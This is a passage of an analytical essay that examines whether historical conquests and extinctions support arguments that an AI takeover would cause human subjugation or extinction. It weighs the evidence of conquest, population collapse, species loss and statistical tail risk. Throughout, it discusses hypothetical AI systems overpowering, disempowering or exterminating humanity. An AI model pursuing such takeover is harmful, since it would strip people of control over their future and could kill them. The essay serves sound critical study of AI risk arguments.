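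A judge might also go below the divorce figure. According to the law firm Porter Dodson, the Inheritance Act now expressly provides that the comparison with divorce sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on a surviving spouse's claim. So even "at least £350,000" depends on the premise that a widow ranks above a divorced wife on whatever scale is used to set the award. Parliament has declined to make that a general rule, perhaps because a dead man's estate may have other people to support, although Mrs Besterman's husband had no such duty to anyone but her.

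In *Exposing Fake Logic*, Sion reads the lawyer's argument more charitably, as resting on an unstated premise that awards should be proportional to a wife's loyalty. With that premise, a larger award does follow. Sion calls this kind of argument "a crescendo". But to raise the award from £350,000 to £450,000 by strict proportion, the court would have had to find Mrs Besterman about 29% more loyal than the imaginary divorced wife, and it's hard to see how anyone could have established that.

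### The second threshold

Sion has a short proof that a larger result never follows from the comparison alone. It takes only a few inequalities. Let *s* be the degree to which the source has the relevant property, *t* the degree to which the target has it, and *h* the threshold for the result we saw in the source. The premises of an ordinary a fortiori argument say that:

*t* > *s* and *s* ≥ *h*

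It follows that *t* > *h*, so the target gets the same result.

Now suppose we want a greater result for the target. That result needs a threshold of its own, which we can call *H*, and we may suppose that *H* is higher than *h*. To reach the new conclusion we would have to know that *t* is at least as great as *H*. But all we have is:

*t* > *h* and *H* > *h*

Both numbers are above *h*, but we can't tell from that which is larger. If Anna and Ben are both taller than Clara, we still don't know whether Anna is taller than Ben.

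The premises also include a result at *h* but none at *H*. We added the greater result and its threshold ourselves when we wrote the conclusion we wanted. In Sion's terminology, a valid argument of this kind has four terms. The proportional version adds a fifth, which has to come from outside these premises.

Sion illustrates this with prices. Suppose product A is more expensive than product B, and a certain quantity of B costs $1,000. We can infer that the same quantity of A costs at least $1,000. A price list may show that it costs $1,250, but that figure comes from the list, and someone who has the list doesn't need the inference.

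Prices are an unusually favourable case for a larger conclusion, because "more expensive" is already a statement about price. We know that A costs more than $1,000, even if we can't say whether it costs $1,001 or $5,000. The premise of the argument from conquest is that AI would be more powerful than Cortés, which is a statement about power rather than severity. We would need a further premise to conclude that the outcome would be even slightly worse than the one in Mexico.

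### Three worlds in which the premises are true

Suppose we could measure one side's advantage over another, and that the conquerors' advantage was 40 and AI's will be 90. Suppose we also know that any advantage of 40 or more leads to subjugation or something worse. These numbers are invented and much more precise than anything we could know about real conquests, which should help the argument. The table shows three ways the world might be.

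| Advantage at which extinction follows | Outcome at 40 | Outcome at 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Subjugation | Extinction |
| 120 | Subjugation | Subjugation |
| No level | Subjugation | Subjugation |

All the premises are true in every row. The conquerors had an advantage of 40 and subjugated people, AI has a larger advantage, and at 90 the outcome is subjugation or worse. Further study of the conquest couldn't show which row is correct, because the rows differ only in what happens above 40. The last row is a real possibility, because if killing everyone also takes a motive, there may be no amount of power at which extinction follows from power alone.

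Duarte d'Almeida identifies the general form of the mistake. If a source falls short of a threshold, a target that ranks higher may or may not reach it. Suppose the friend happily drinks cider. Whisky is stronger, but we can't tell from this whether he will refuse it. Cortés's advantage is like the cider, because it didn't lead to the extinction of the people he conquered. We can infer only that smaller advantages would also fall short. If an advantage of 40 is too small to cause extinction, so is an advantage of 30.

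A larger advantage makes it more likely that AI has passed whatever threshold there is, but this may not be enough to settle the matter. Suppose somebody thinks the three rows of the table are equally probable. For that person, the chance of extinction is one in three if AI's advantage is 90, and two in three if it is 130, which passes both thresholds. The chance never rises above two in three, because in the last row no amount of power is enough.

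But those thirds did not come from the conquest. Someone else might give the last row a probability of 98% and the other two 1% each. The chance of extinction would then be 1% at an advantage of 90 and 2% at 130. Both people accept everything the conquest shows, but their estimates still differ widely because they started with different views about what it takes to cause extinction.

### Does keeping the same result also need a reason?

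Wiseman argues that people who stop at the source's result are also choosing an amount. They assume a ratio of one to one, which is mathematically no better justified than any other. Wiseman also thinks that most everyday a fortiori arguments are inductive, meaning that they make their conclusions probable but not certain.

This is a good objection to anyone who treats the source's result as the best estimate for the target. If we know that product A costs more than $1,000, then $1,000 is a silly guess at its price. A guess of about $1,200 would be better, and experience with similar products could improve it. Similarly, someone who thinks that harm tends to increase with power can reasonably expect an AI takeover to be worse than the conquest of Mexico.

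Such an estimate needs evidence about how the result changes with the degree, which a single source can't provide. Suppose that the conquerors, with their advantage of 40, killed 20% of the population. If deaths are proportional to the advantage, AI's advantage of 90 would kill 45%. If deaths grow with the square of the advantage, the result is just over 100%, so everyone would die. If a more powerful conqueror wins sooner and fights fewer battles, AI could kill less than 20%. The one conquest is consistent with all three possibilities, so it can't show which is right.

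Deaths are also easy to work with because we can count them, so we can say that one war killed twice as large a share of the population as another. Subjugation and extinction don't come with numbers, so we would have to choose the numbers ourselves, and that choice would largely determine the answer.

Another objection is that many sound a fortiori arguments have no single scale. In a 2014 case, the British judge Lord Kerr asked whether a human rights guarantee of free elections to the legislature might also cover the referendum on Scottish independence. He reasoned that if voting for a representative is important enough to protect, voting on the form of government could hardly be less important. Duarte d'Almeida reconstructs this with a scale of political importance, but no one can measure political importance as they can measure alcohol. It presumably combines several considerations, such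 as how many people a vote affects and how hard it is to reverse.

We don't always have to combine the factors into a single score. If one army has better weapons, better information and more soldiers than another, we can conclude that it is stronger without deciding how much each advantage matters. In the same way, an a fortiori argument can rest on the fact that the target matches or exceeds the source in everything that made the difference. This doesn't work when the target is ahead in some respects and behind in others. AI may be far ahead of Cortés in speed and planning, but it would face a far larger population. Anyone who gives AI a 90 and Cortés a 40 must already have weighed these differences against each other.

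An a fortiori argument can work without a single scale, as the objection says, but that doesn't support a more severe conclusion. Concluding that the harm is proportional to the distance between the source and the target requires a common scale on which to measure that distance.

### A floor without a ceiling

If its premises are true, the argument from conquest shows that AI could cause an outcome at least as bad as subjugation. It doesn't rule out a worse one, such as extinction.

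Even the source's result carries over only if it continues to follow however far above the threshold we go, and that isn't true of every scale. Sion notes in *Exposing Fake Logic* that a single scale can have ups and downs, with more than one threshold. The Belgian wine law, for example, banned the sale of two litres but not of ten. Similarly, fish that die in water at 10 degrees may thrive at 25 but die at 40. If a sufficiently powerful AI had no use for subjects, subjugation might follow from an advantage of 40 and stop following somewhere below 90. At 90, the outcome could be worse than subjugation or better.

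To get from the floor to extinction, the argument needs another premise. There are three kinds that would do.

- **A higher threshold that the target is known to meet.** If we knew that extinction follows from an advantage of 60, and that AI's advantage will be 90, we could conclude that everyone will die. The evidence for the figure of 60 could not come from Mexico. It would have to come from a case in which extinction actually happened, or from some direct knowledge of what it takes to kill everyone. The threshold for extinction might even be lower than the one for subjugation, because destroying something can be easier than governing it. A man with a bomb can blow up a parliament that he could never have controlled.
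- **A measured relation between degree and result.** With a good number of conquests, each with a known advantage and a known outcome, we could try to work out how severity changes with power. We would still have to assume that the relation holds well beyond the cases we had measured. A spring stretches in proportion to the weight on it, until the weight is heavy enough to deform it.
- **A separate mechanism.** To conclude that the friend will leave the room when someone pours whisky, we would need to know something else about him, perhaps that the smell of spirits makes him ill. Soares's claim about AI's use of the world's resources is a premise of this kind, because it gives a reason for everyone to die, which was missing in Mexico.

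People often leave such a premise unstated, as Mrs Besterman's lawyer did. Duarte d'Almeida observes that leaving premises out can make an a fortiori argument more persuasive but harder to check. One way to find the missing premise is to remove the source and see what still follows. If AI would use up everything people need to live, and nobody could stop it, then everyone would die even if Cortés had never reached Yucatán. The conquest might still help to show that nobody could stop AI. But if AI would leave people enough to live on, adding the conquest to the argument doesn't make extinction follow.

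## What outcomes do the usual precedents show?

An argument from a past conquest can support only outcomes that occurred in that conquest. The three conquerors in Kokotajlo's post all beat much larger opponents, but the results ranged from the loss of some harbours to the collapse of a civilisation.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

After the fall of the Aztec capital, the Spaniards broke the treaties they had signed with their native allies and took control of the whole region. Eleven years later, in 1532, Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory with 168 soldiers. The Inca empire was much bigger than the Aztec one, but a civil war and an epidemic had weakened it. Pizarro got a meeting with the emperor by promising peace, killed his retinue and took him hostage. For months Pizarro gave orders through the emperor, then murdered him and took the capital with the help of some of the Inca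 generals. The Spaniards then ruled through a puppet emperor, Manco Inca, who escaped and led a rebellion that wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but failed to retake the capital. The Spaniards did not gain complete control until 1572.

The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque had a more limited aim. In 1506 he helped his king plan to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. By 1513 he had seized them, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, and sometimes against enemies who had more cannon than he did. Like the Spaniards, he depended on local allies. But he did not overthrow the great inland empires, and most of their subjects probably never saw a Portuguese soldier.

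Kokotajlo doubts that weapons alone explain these victories. If Cortés had handed his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left, they would probably not have taken over Mexico. Kokotajlo thinks the conquerors also had better strategy and diplomacy because they had experience. Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had been seizing ports around Africa for a century. An AI would have no practice at taking over the world, but Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might have the same effect as experience.

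He argues that a small force can win easily, even when the invaders know little about the place and keep fighting one another. He calls the conquerors successful only in the sense that they achieved their goals, and he gives no death toll for any of the three conquests. Taken a fortiori, this suggests that a far more capable AI could achieve its goals too. Depending on those goals, the outcome could be milder than the loss of some harbours or much worse than the fall of Mexico.

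### How much did the Spaniards conquer?

The post led to a long exchange with a reader who thought that calling Cortés a conqueror repeated his propaganda. Drawing on recent histories of European expansion, the reader argued that Cortés and Pizarro had toppled two young, unpopular empires with help from the empires' local enemies. Most people in the Americas came under real Spanish control much later, if at all. Conditions in the silver mines were horrific, but only a small fraction of the population worked there. The Maya, who had no single empire to capture, resisted far better, and their last independent kingdom did not fall until 1697. In India the Portuguese were one minor power among many, and they achieved little in Japan and less in China.

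Kokotajlo accepted most of these facts but kept the word "conquer". He considered a people conquered once they no longer had a realistic chance of driving the invaders out, even if the worst effects took another century. He granted that the result "wasn't complete genocide", but the Spaniards had enslaved people, suppressed their religions and destroyed their temples, and he thought this was "good enough" for an analogy with AI takeover.

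He is right to use the Aztecs to warn about takeover, because they were the weaker side and lost control of their future. An argument for extinction needs a case in which the weaker side was wiped out, and he conceded that the Aztecs were not.

Alliances also matter for severity, because people on the losing continent didn't all lose equally. The Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs who fought beside Cortés, kept their original names and the right to bear arms, and were exempt from some tribute. *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, an essay by an admitted amateur in the subject, gives these details and raises the possibility that other groups could have won similar terms by allying early, or that the Tlaxcalans gained only at their neighbours' expense.

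### How many people died in the Americas?

The heaviest losses came across the Americas after 1492. *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (Koch, Brierley and colleagues, 2019) estimates that the population there fell by 90%, from 60.5 million in 1492 to about 6 million in 1600. In central Mexico, it may have fallen from 20 million to 2.7 million within fifty years of Cortés's landing. In the Inca heartland, it fell from about 9 million to 670,000 by 1620.

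The figures for 1492 are much less certain than those for 1600 because no usable census survives from before the Europeans came. Koch and colleagues collected 119 published estimates for seven regions, treated them as equally good, combined them in every possible way and took the median total. Half of the combinations gave a total between 44.8 and 78.2 million.

Book and Sword's *The Population of the Americas in 1492 is Disputed*, a blog post by an ancient historian, objects that the middle of a set of guesses is still a guess. Estimates for central Mexico alone run from 2.2 to 52 million. The guesses also tend to be too high, because later counts of survivors set a minimum but nothing sets a maximum.

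How severe the collapse looks depends heavily on the starting figure. Suppose that 6 million people were alive in the Americas in 1600. If the population in 1492 was 8.4 million, as the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber estimated in 1939, it fell by 29%. If it was 112 million, the top of Henry Dobyns's range from 1966, it fell by about 95%. Most recent estimates are between 45 and 60 million, which would mean a fall of 87 to 90%.

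Newer methods haven't settled the question. Than (2011), in *Massive Population Drop Found for Native Americans, DNA Shows*, reports a genetic study that estimated the population fell by only about half. Book and Sword points out that some peoples vanished and others don't want strangers to collect their DNA, so the sample may leave out some of the groups that suffered most. Some of the decline may also have come before Europeans arrived. DRI's *New Study Traces Indigenous Population Shifts in North America Before Europeans* describes research indicating that the continent's population peaked around 1150 and then shrank, probably because of drought, among other causes. It recovered briefly before 1500 and fell sharply after Europeans arrived.

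Antarctic ice even holds some evidence. When farmers die and forest grows over their fields, the trees take carbon dioxide out of the air. *Reconciling ice core CO2 and land use change* (King, Bauska and colleagues, 2024) reports a gradual fall in carbon dioxide from 1516 to 1670. This fits a large change in land use across the Americas, but we can't work out from it how many farmers there had been.

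The difference between Koch and colleagues' two totals, which they describe as 54.5 million deaths, is strictly the fall in population from 1492 to 1600. Almost everyone alive in 1492 would have died by 1600 anyway, and the fall also reflects children who were never born because their parents had died young or could not support a family.

On all of these estimates, millions of people and many of their communities survived. About six million Maya are alive today, which by some estimates is as many as there were around 1500. *Continuity and discontinuity in Native American populations* (Tavares, Llamas and Bisso-Machado, 2026) describes maternal lines of descent that connect Maya who lived some 1,300 years ago with people now living in the town of Tixcacaltuyub. So the colonisation of the Americas is a precedent for mass death and subjugation, but not for extinction.

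### How much of the loss was due to disease?

In 1520, a single smallpox epidemic killed an estimated 30 to 50% of Mexico's Indigenous people. Koch and colleagues consider epidemics the main cause of the Indigenous population's collapse, and they show how a series of them could kill so many people. If each of eight new diseases kills 30% of the remaining people, fewer than 6% survive.

Some historians think this explanation has become too popular. The University of Kansas' *Book details misconceptions about smallpox's role in Native depopulation* (2015) quotes Paul Kelton, a historian who studied smallpox among the Cherokee. He disputes the idea that the depopulation was due to "germs above all else", because he thinks it relies on anecdotes rather than a thorough study of how the diseases spread. The publisher of *Beyond Germs*, a 2015 collection of essays on North America, similarly faults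 a generation of scholars for playing down the wars that Europeans incited and the livelihoods they destroyed.

There is no agreed figure for the share of deaths due to disease, and there may not be a single right answer. Suppose that an epidemic kills 30 people in a village of 100 when their neighbours can nurse the sick and bring in the harvest, but kills 60 in a similar village where colonists have taken away most of the healthy workers. All 60 would have survived without the disease, and 30 of them would have survived without the forced labour, so the shares of deaths due to each cause are 100% and 50%, which add up to 150%. Koch and colleagues accept that something like this happened, with war, slavery and famine making the epidemics deadlier.

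Disease matters here because the argument about AI depends on an advantage in power. If the Spaniards had landed with the same weapons and skill but no smallpox, they might still have won, and far fewer people would have died. Afonso's campaign is only a rough test of this, because he seized much less territory than the Spaniards did. The peoples around the Indian Ocean had long lived with the same diseases as Europeans, and no collapse like Mexico's followed the Portuguese victories.

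An early dispute over Kokotajlo's post also centred on disease. After two readers stressed its importance, he added the caveat that small forces win "in times of chaos & disruption, at least". He withdrew the caveat after reading three long histories. Even if he is right that the victories didn't depend on disease, the death toll did. Much of the mass death in Mexico came from an accident of immunity, so even that outcome can't be carried over to AI as a simple result of superior power.

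### Peoples described as extinct

Several smaller peoples lost nearly all their members, and books long described them as extinct. Most of the early figures in the table are rough.

| People | Before | Lowest point | Today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taíno and other Caribbean peoples | Most estimates 300,000–500,000 (1492) | About 22,000 (1570) | Many islanders have Indigenous ancestry, and some identify as Taíno |
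| Aboriginal Tasmanians | 3,000–15,000 (1803) | 47 in the government settlement (1847), with other families living outside it | About 30,000 people in Tasmania identify as Indigenous |
| Moriori of the Chatham Islands | About 1,700 (1835) | 101 (1862) | About 1,000 people identify as Moriori |
| Beothuk of Newfoundland | Perhaps 500–2,000 (around 1500) | No known survivors after 1829 | No Beothuk community |

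The Taíno lived on Hispaniola, where Columbus landed in 1492, and on neighbouring islands. Spanish officials counted 60,000 Indigenous people on Hispaniola in 1508. The friar Bartolomé de las Casas put the original population at 4 million, which would mean a loss of 98.5% in sixteen years. Some geneticists now suspect that the usual figures for the Caribbean are at least ten times too high. If the original population of Hispaniola was 400,000, a tenth of las Casas's figure, the loss would be 85%.

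The Taíno left descendants. *Reconstructing the Population Genetic History of the Caribbean* traces Indigenous ancestry in present-day people of Cuba, Puerto Rico and Hispaniola. *Genetic ancestry, admixture, and population structure in rural Dominica* reports that even more Indigenous lineages survived on Dominica, where steep mountains sheltered people fleeing colonial violence and slavery.

In Tasmania, the British killed many of the Aboriginal people, and disease killed many more. In the 1830s the government moved most of the survivors to Flinders Island, where the deaths continued. Sealers had carried off Aboriginal women to other islands in Bass Strait, and much of today's Aboriginal community descends from the families these women raised there. But when Truganini died in 1876, newspapers called her the last of her people. The belief that Aboriginal Tasmanians no longer existed made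 it harder for their descendants to claim land or recognition.

The Moriori had a law against killing when about 900 Māori invaded their islands in 1835. The invaders killed some 300 of them and enslaved the rest, many of whom died of disease. The Moriori population fell by about 94% in 27 years. Popular accounts declared the Moriori extinct after the death in 1933 of Tommy Solomon, supposedly the last person of unmixed Moriori descent.

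The Beothuk came closest to complete extinction. European settlers occupied the coasts where they fished, and hunger, tuberculosis and violence killed them off over two centuries. Shanawdithit, the last known Beothuk, died in 1829. According to Mi'kmaq tradition, some Beothuk joined Mi'kmaq families, so the Beothuk may have descendants too.

A people can therefore end as a community while its descendants live on. A community can also survive after losing most of its maternal lineages. Tavares and colleagues cite research on southern Brazil and Uruguay, where Indigenous groups still exist but retain less than 5% of the variety in maternal DNA from before European contact. Some of the missing lineages survive among neighbours of mixed descent. Human extinction would be more final, because nobody would be left to marry into another group or revive a language from old recordings.

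These four peoples also lived on islands, and three of them had very small populations to begin with. Losing 99.9% of a population of 1,700 leaves one or two people, who can't rebuild it, whereas the same proportional loss would leave about eight million people worldwide.

### Australia and New Zealand

Tasmania was part of the wider colonisation of Australia, which is the first conquest discussed in the January 2026 essay on thirteen dangers of superintelligence. The same essay contains the a fortiori argument from Cortés. The settlers in Australia took the land and treated Aboriginal institutions as negligible. The essay uses this as evidence that an AI could make human interests as politically irrelevant as those of colonised peoples were in the European empires. The example supports this claim about disempowerment well, but it would support a claim about extinction much less well. Australia's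 Indigenous population fell from at least 300,000 in 1788 to under 100,000 in the early twentieth century, but it is now close to a million.

The essay's other examples of takeover include the Norman knights, the East India Company, the Bolsheviks and Sam Altman's return as head of OpenAI five days after the board dismissed him. Only one of its takeover examples ends in extinction, and it concerns rats, snakes and other invasive animals. Because the essay selects cases in which something went badly wrong, its list can show that a pattern is real but not how often meetings between unequal parties follow it.

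We learn more by comparing cases that ended differently. The British colonised both Australia and New Zealand. The Māori lost most of their land, but they kept more of it than Aboriginal Australians did, along with more of their culture and legal standing. *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts* offers several explanations. The Māori had adopted muskets, built sophisticated fortifications and had chiefs with whom the British could negotiate. The British also arrived in force about fifty years later than in Australia, by which time the treatment of Aboriginal people had become an embarrassment in Britain.

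This comparison is some evidence that a smaller gap in power leads to a milder outcome, but the Moriori case is evidence against it. The Moriori and their Māori invaders descended from the same Polynesian settlers, and their technology differed little apart from the invaders' muskets. Yet the Moriori lost about as large a share of their people as central Mexico did to the Spaniards and their diseases. Showing that severity rises with the advantage in power would require many more cases, and a way to separate the effect of power from the effects of population size, disease and what the stronger side wanted.

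### What happened to other species

Since no conquest has killed every human, people who want a precedent for extinction usually turn to other species. Neanderthals, the closest to us, lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years and disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after modern humans spread into their territory. Competition with modern humans is a leading explanation, though small numbers, inbreeding and changes in climate may have contributed. Some Neanderthals had children with modern humans, and most people with ancestry from outside Africa carry about 2% Neanderthal DNA.

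Many large mammals went extinct as humans spread around the world. North America lost about 70% of its genera of large mammals (a genus is a group of closely related species), while Africa, where the animals had evolved alongside humans, lost about 20%. Researchers still disagree about how many of these losses were due to hunting and how many to a changing climate.

There is no such doubt about Steller's sea cow, a huge relative of the dugong that lived in the Bering Sea. The naturalist Georg Steller described it in 1741, and by 1768 hunters had exterminated it. They had come for the fur of sea otters and killed the sea cows for food on the way. The extinction was a side effect of the fur hunt, and Soares expects people to die in the same way if AI systems don't care about them. The sea otters survived, though only about 2,000 remained when governments agreed to protect them in 1911. There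 are now more than 100,000.

Gorillas and chimpanzees are still alive, though in much smaller numbers than before. People cleared forests for land and timber and hunted the apes for meat, without setting out to reduce their numbers. Chimpanzees now depend for their survival on human decisions they can't influence, which makes them an example of disempowerment without extinction. Mountain gorillas have increased from about 250 in the early 1980s to more than 1,000 because people decided to protect them.

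The United States had about 26 million horses and mules at the peak, shortly before 1920, and about 3 million by 1960, after cars and tractors had taken over their work. Owners bred fewer animals and sent many to slaughter. The number of horses has since risen to over six million, mostly because people enjoy riding and keeping them. These numbers changed because horses' usefulness to people changed. Humans were just as far ahead of horses in 1900 as in 1960, so a difference in power can't explain the collapse or the recovery.

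### "Sometimes" and "by default"

Matthew Barnett, one of the readers who had pressed Kokotajlo about disease, discussed the Neanderthal example in a later online debate. He had argued that a war between AIs and humans would be damaging to both sides, so AIs might do better by trading with people. Someone replied that violence had also harmed our ancestors, who had no single leader and often fought each other in groups, but the Neanderthals still died out.

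Barnett answered by distinguishing two claims:

1. When two populations live alongside each other, the less intelligent one sometimes dies out through competition and violence.
2. By default, the more intelligent population develops goals that lead to the other's extinction, unless it shares the other's values.

The goals in the second claim are those, such as gaining resources, that help with almost any further aim. Barnett thinks the first claim is clearly true and is enough to show that AI is risky. He rejects the second, which he considers popular among people who worry about AI. He also doubts that Neanderthals were less intelligent than our ancestors. If they were not, they would not be a good example of either claim.

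One genuine example is enough to show that a weaker population sometimes dies out. To show that this happens by default, we would need to know how often it happens, which depends on what we count. Of about 6,500 mammal species, fewer than 2% have gone extinct since 1500. If we count only the large mammals of North America at the end of the last ice age, about 70% of genera died out. If we count other kinds of human, the figure is 100%, including the Neanderthals, their Asian relatives the Denisovans, and at least one small-bodied species on the island of Flores, all of which were alive a hundred thousand years ago.

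There is a case for using each of these groups. The figure for all mammals is probably too low for our purpose, because many bats and mice live where people have little use for the land. It also describes an unfinished process, since about a quarter of the surviving species are at risk. The figure for other humans comes from a handful of cases that we know very little about. It is hard to see how anyone could get a reliable rate for AI from figures that range from 2% to 100%.

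A defender of the second claim might fairly treat human conquests as an exception, because conquerors and conquered are the same species and share many values. The survivors of those conquests then don't count against the claim, but conquests such as Cortés's can't be used as evidence for extinction by default either.

### The cost of a more severe precedent

Steller's sea cow went extinct, so someone arguing from it doesn't have to move from subjugation to extinction, and dayo doesn't block the conclusion. But the argument is weaker in other ways.

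The premise about power is harder to accept. To argue a fortiori from the sea cow, we have to believe that a superintelligence's advantage over humanity would be greater than that of armed hunters over a slow animal that could neither hide nor fight back. This could be true of a sufficiently advanced AI, but many people would hesitate to accept it, even if they readily accept that a superintelligence would have a greater advantage over humanity than Cortés had over the Aztecs.

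Brown tree snakes wiped out most of the native forest birds on Guam because they could climb to the nests at night and the birds had no defences against such a predator. An AI might be better than people at planning, persuasion and research, but the snakes' advantage wasn't intelligence, so the AI wouldn't have more of what made them destructive. The case shows that a newcomer can destroy the inhabitants of an island, but it doesn't give us a scale on which AI ranks higher than the snakes.

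The victims also differ. Unlike animals such as the birds of Guam, people can negotiate, copy an opponent's technology as the Māori did, and notice that they are dying out. They also design and train the AI systems that might threaten them. These differences may not save anyone from a superintelligence, but they are reasons to be less confident that we would meet the same fate. The human peoples who were destroyed are much more like us in these respects, but their destruction was less severe than human extinction would be. Most of them left descendants, and each was far smaller than humanity is now and lived in far fewer places.

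A precedent chosen because it ended in extinction is also weak evidence of how likely extinction is. A critic can answer the example of the sea cow with the sea otter, which survived the same hunters in the same waters, and the example of the Beothuk with the Maya, who also survived.

Switching to a precedent that ended in extinction doesn't by itself make human extinction more likely. Suppose someone starts from the conquest of Mexico and thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will subdue humanity, and a 20% chance that everyone will die if it does. The chance of extinction by this route is 10%. A critic points out that the conquest doesn't support the 20% figure, so this person switches to the sea cow, which hunters drove to extinction. They must now estimate how likely AI is to gain the power the hunters had and use it with the same result. If their beliefs haven't changed, they should still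 say 10%, because this is the same event described differently. The sea cow's extinction gives them no reason to expect an AI to behave like the hunters rather than like the people who protect mountain gorillas, and they would need such a reason to justify a higher figure.

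## Is the worst outcome on record a limit on what can be inferred?

An argument from conquest sets a minimum for how bad an AI takeover could be, but no maximum. A sceptic may reply that experience sets the maximum, because people have been conquering one another for thousands of years and humanity is still here. The sceptic concludes that an AI takeover might subjugate people or kill a great many of them, but that extinction is not worth considering.

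### The tallest mountain

The writer and former trader Nassim Taleb calls this kind of reasoning the Lucretius problem, in a passage from his book *Antifragile* quoted in Farnam Street's *Lucretius problem*. The name comes from the Roman poet Lucretius, who described a fool who believes the tallest mountain he has seen is the tallest in the world. Taleb objects that the worst event on record was itself unprecedented when it happened. Anyone who had treated the earlier record as a limit would have ruled it out.

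Value Investing World's *From Nassim Taleb in Antifragile* (2020) includes two of Taleb's examples. In the first, scribes in ancient Egypt used the Nile's high-water mark as their estimate of the worst future flood. In the second, the operator of Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant had prepared for a tsunami of about 6 metres, but the one that struck in 2011 was about 14 metres high.

In Bet On It's *A Simple Black Swan Proof*, the economist Bryan Caplan thinks no statistics are needed to show that the worst event of all time can't be milder than the worst on record, and may well exceed it. If the worst event has already happened, it is the one on record, and if it is still to come, it will be worse.

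We can find the chance of a new record by simple counting, though not from Caplan's argument. Suppose we have 100 floods on record and the next one comes from the same process. Each of the 101 floods is equally likely to be the largest, so the chance that the next one sets a record is 1 in 101. To know how far it might exceed the old record, we have to know something about how floods vary in size.

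Flood engineers often have to decide whether to plan for a flood worse than any on record. In 1953 a North Sea storm raised the water at Hook of Holland to 3.85 metres above the Dutch reference level, and the flood killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands. The commission that planned new defences used the tide records to estimate the level that the sea would exceed only once in 10,000 years, and chose 5 metres. Nobody had measured a flood that high there, and the records covered far less than 10,000 years.

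### Extending the curve

To estimate the chance of an event larger than any on record, statisticians fit a curve to the recorded events and extend it. For many kinds of disaster, the curve that fits best is a power law. For events above some minimum size *m*, the chance that an event is larger than *x* is:

P(X > x) = (x/m)^(−α)

The number α determines how quickly events become rarer as they get bigger. A smaller α makes very large events more common. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed because the far end of its curve, the tail, holds more probability than the tail of a bell curve.

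Suppose that α is 1 and we have recorded 100 events. Each event has a 1 in 100 chance of exceeding 100*m*, so the largest of the 100 is probably near 100*m*. Each new event has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding 1,000*m*, ten times that size, so the chance that at least one of the next 100 events does is almost 10%.

The answer would be very different if the probability of larger events fell exponentially with their size. If the chance of exceeding the record were again 1 in 100, the chance of exceeding ten times the record would be 1 in 100 raised to the tenth power, or 1 in 100 billion billion. The record would still not be a strict limit, but we could assume for practical purposes that no event will exceed it tenfold.

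Human height behaves in this second way, and nobody expects to meet someone ten times as tall as the tallest person on record. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) imagines that heights in the United States followed a power law with the same average as now. About 180 million Americans would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone who had met a few thousand of these people could not tell from them how tall the tallest was.

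### How large can a war get?

The meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed in the 1940s that the sizes of wars follow a power law. Clauset, a computer scientist, tested this in a 2018 study, whose results the 2019 chapter restates. Using data on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, he found that a power law fits the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. His estimate of α in the formula above is about 0.53. (Clauset gives 1.53 because the exponent in his version of the formula is higher by one.) At this value, a war ten times as large is only about 3.4 times as rare.

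The Second World War is the largest war on record, with 16.6 million battle deaths in these data. If wars keep starting at the same rate and their sizes keep following the same curve, Clauset calculates a 43% chance of at least one war that large or larger in any given century. He also finds that the lack of such a war since 1945 doesn't show that the risk has fallen. Long quiet periods are common when a few huge wars cause most of the deaths. According to the University of Colorado Boulder (2018), the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be a statistically significant trend.

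Statisticians at the University of Oslo reached partly different, more hopeful conclusions from the same data. HumanProgress' *A new entry in the decline of war debate* quotes a reanalysis that finds a decline in war once it includes civil wars and measures deaths as a share of world population. Even if the risk has fallen, a war larger than the Second World War remains possible.

Clauset also extended the curve to a war with a billion battle deaths. *Why our postwar long peace is fragile*, in Nautilus, gives a median wait of 1,339 years for such a war and a 5% chance that it comes within 400 years. Clauset warned against using these figures as predictions. If wars had always followed the present curve, a war of that size would probably have happened already, so he concludes that the rules of conflict must have changed more than 200 years ago. One reason is that the world had fewer than a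 billion people until about 1800. The number of people alive partly limited how deadly the worst war on record could be.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, covered a much longer period, using 565 conflicts since the year 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. They estimated α at about 0.63. When α is 1 or less, the formula gives an infinite average, so the average of the recorded events never settles and keeps jumping upwards as extremely deadly conflicts are added. But the true average can't be infinite, because a war can't kill more people than exist.

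They solve this by stretching the scale. If *y* is the number of deaths, *H* the world population and *L* the size of the smallest conflict they include, they replace *y* with:

z = L − H ln((H − y)/(H − L))

Cirillo and Taleb stretch war death tolls onto a scale with no upper limit so that they can fit a power law to them, then convert the results back into real deaths. With a world population of 7.2 billion, 72 million deaths become 72.4 million on the stretched scale, so most recorded wars hardly change. But 3.6 billion deaths become 5 billion, 99% of the population becomes 33 billion, and the whole population becomes infinity.

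The method estimates an average death toll for large conflicts that takes into account very large ones that haven't happened yet. Scaled to today's population, the recorded conflicts that killed at least 145,000 people killed 17.7 million on average. Cirillo and Taleb estimate that the true average is 36.9 million, about twice as many. Many of the old death tolls are doubtful (the 13 million they list for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China could be ten times too high), but their estimate of α hardly changed when they varied the figures or removed some wars at random.

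The deadliest conflict in Cirillo and Taleb's data as a share of humanity, the wars of China's Three Kingdoms period, killed about 19% of the people alive. Any estimate for a war that kills half of humanity, let alone all of it, therefore comes from a part of the curve where they have no data. They later used the same method on epidemics, and the physicist Álvaro Corral, in *Moments of undersampled distributions* (2024), calls the method "unphysical" because it concentrates probability close to the death of everyone. With the numbers he uses, about one in six epidemics that killed more than 63% of humanity would leave fewer than 100 people alive. This result follows from the choice of formula, and nothing in the history of epidemics suggests it.

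Corral tried other ways of ending the curve. Depending on which he used, the average toll of an epidemic that kills more than 200,000 people ranged from 2.7 million to 29.9 million, and we can't tell from the 72 recorded epidemics which is right. This is a serious problem for any precise estimate, but all his curves allow for epidemics much worse than the worst on record.

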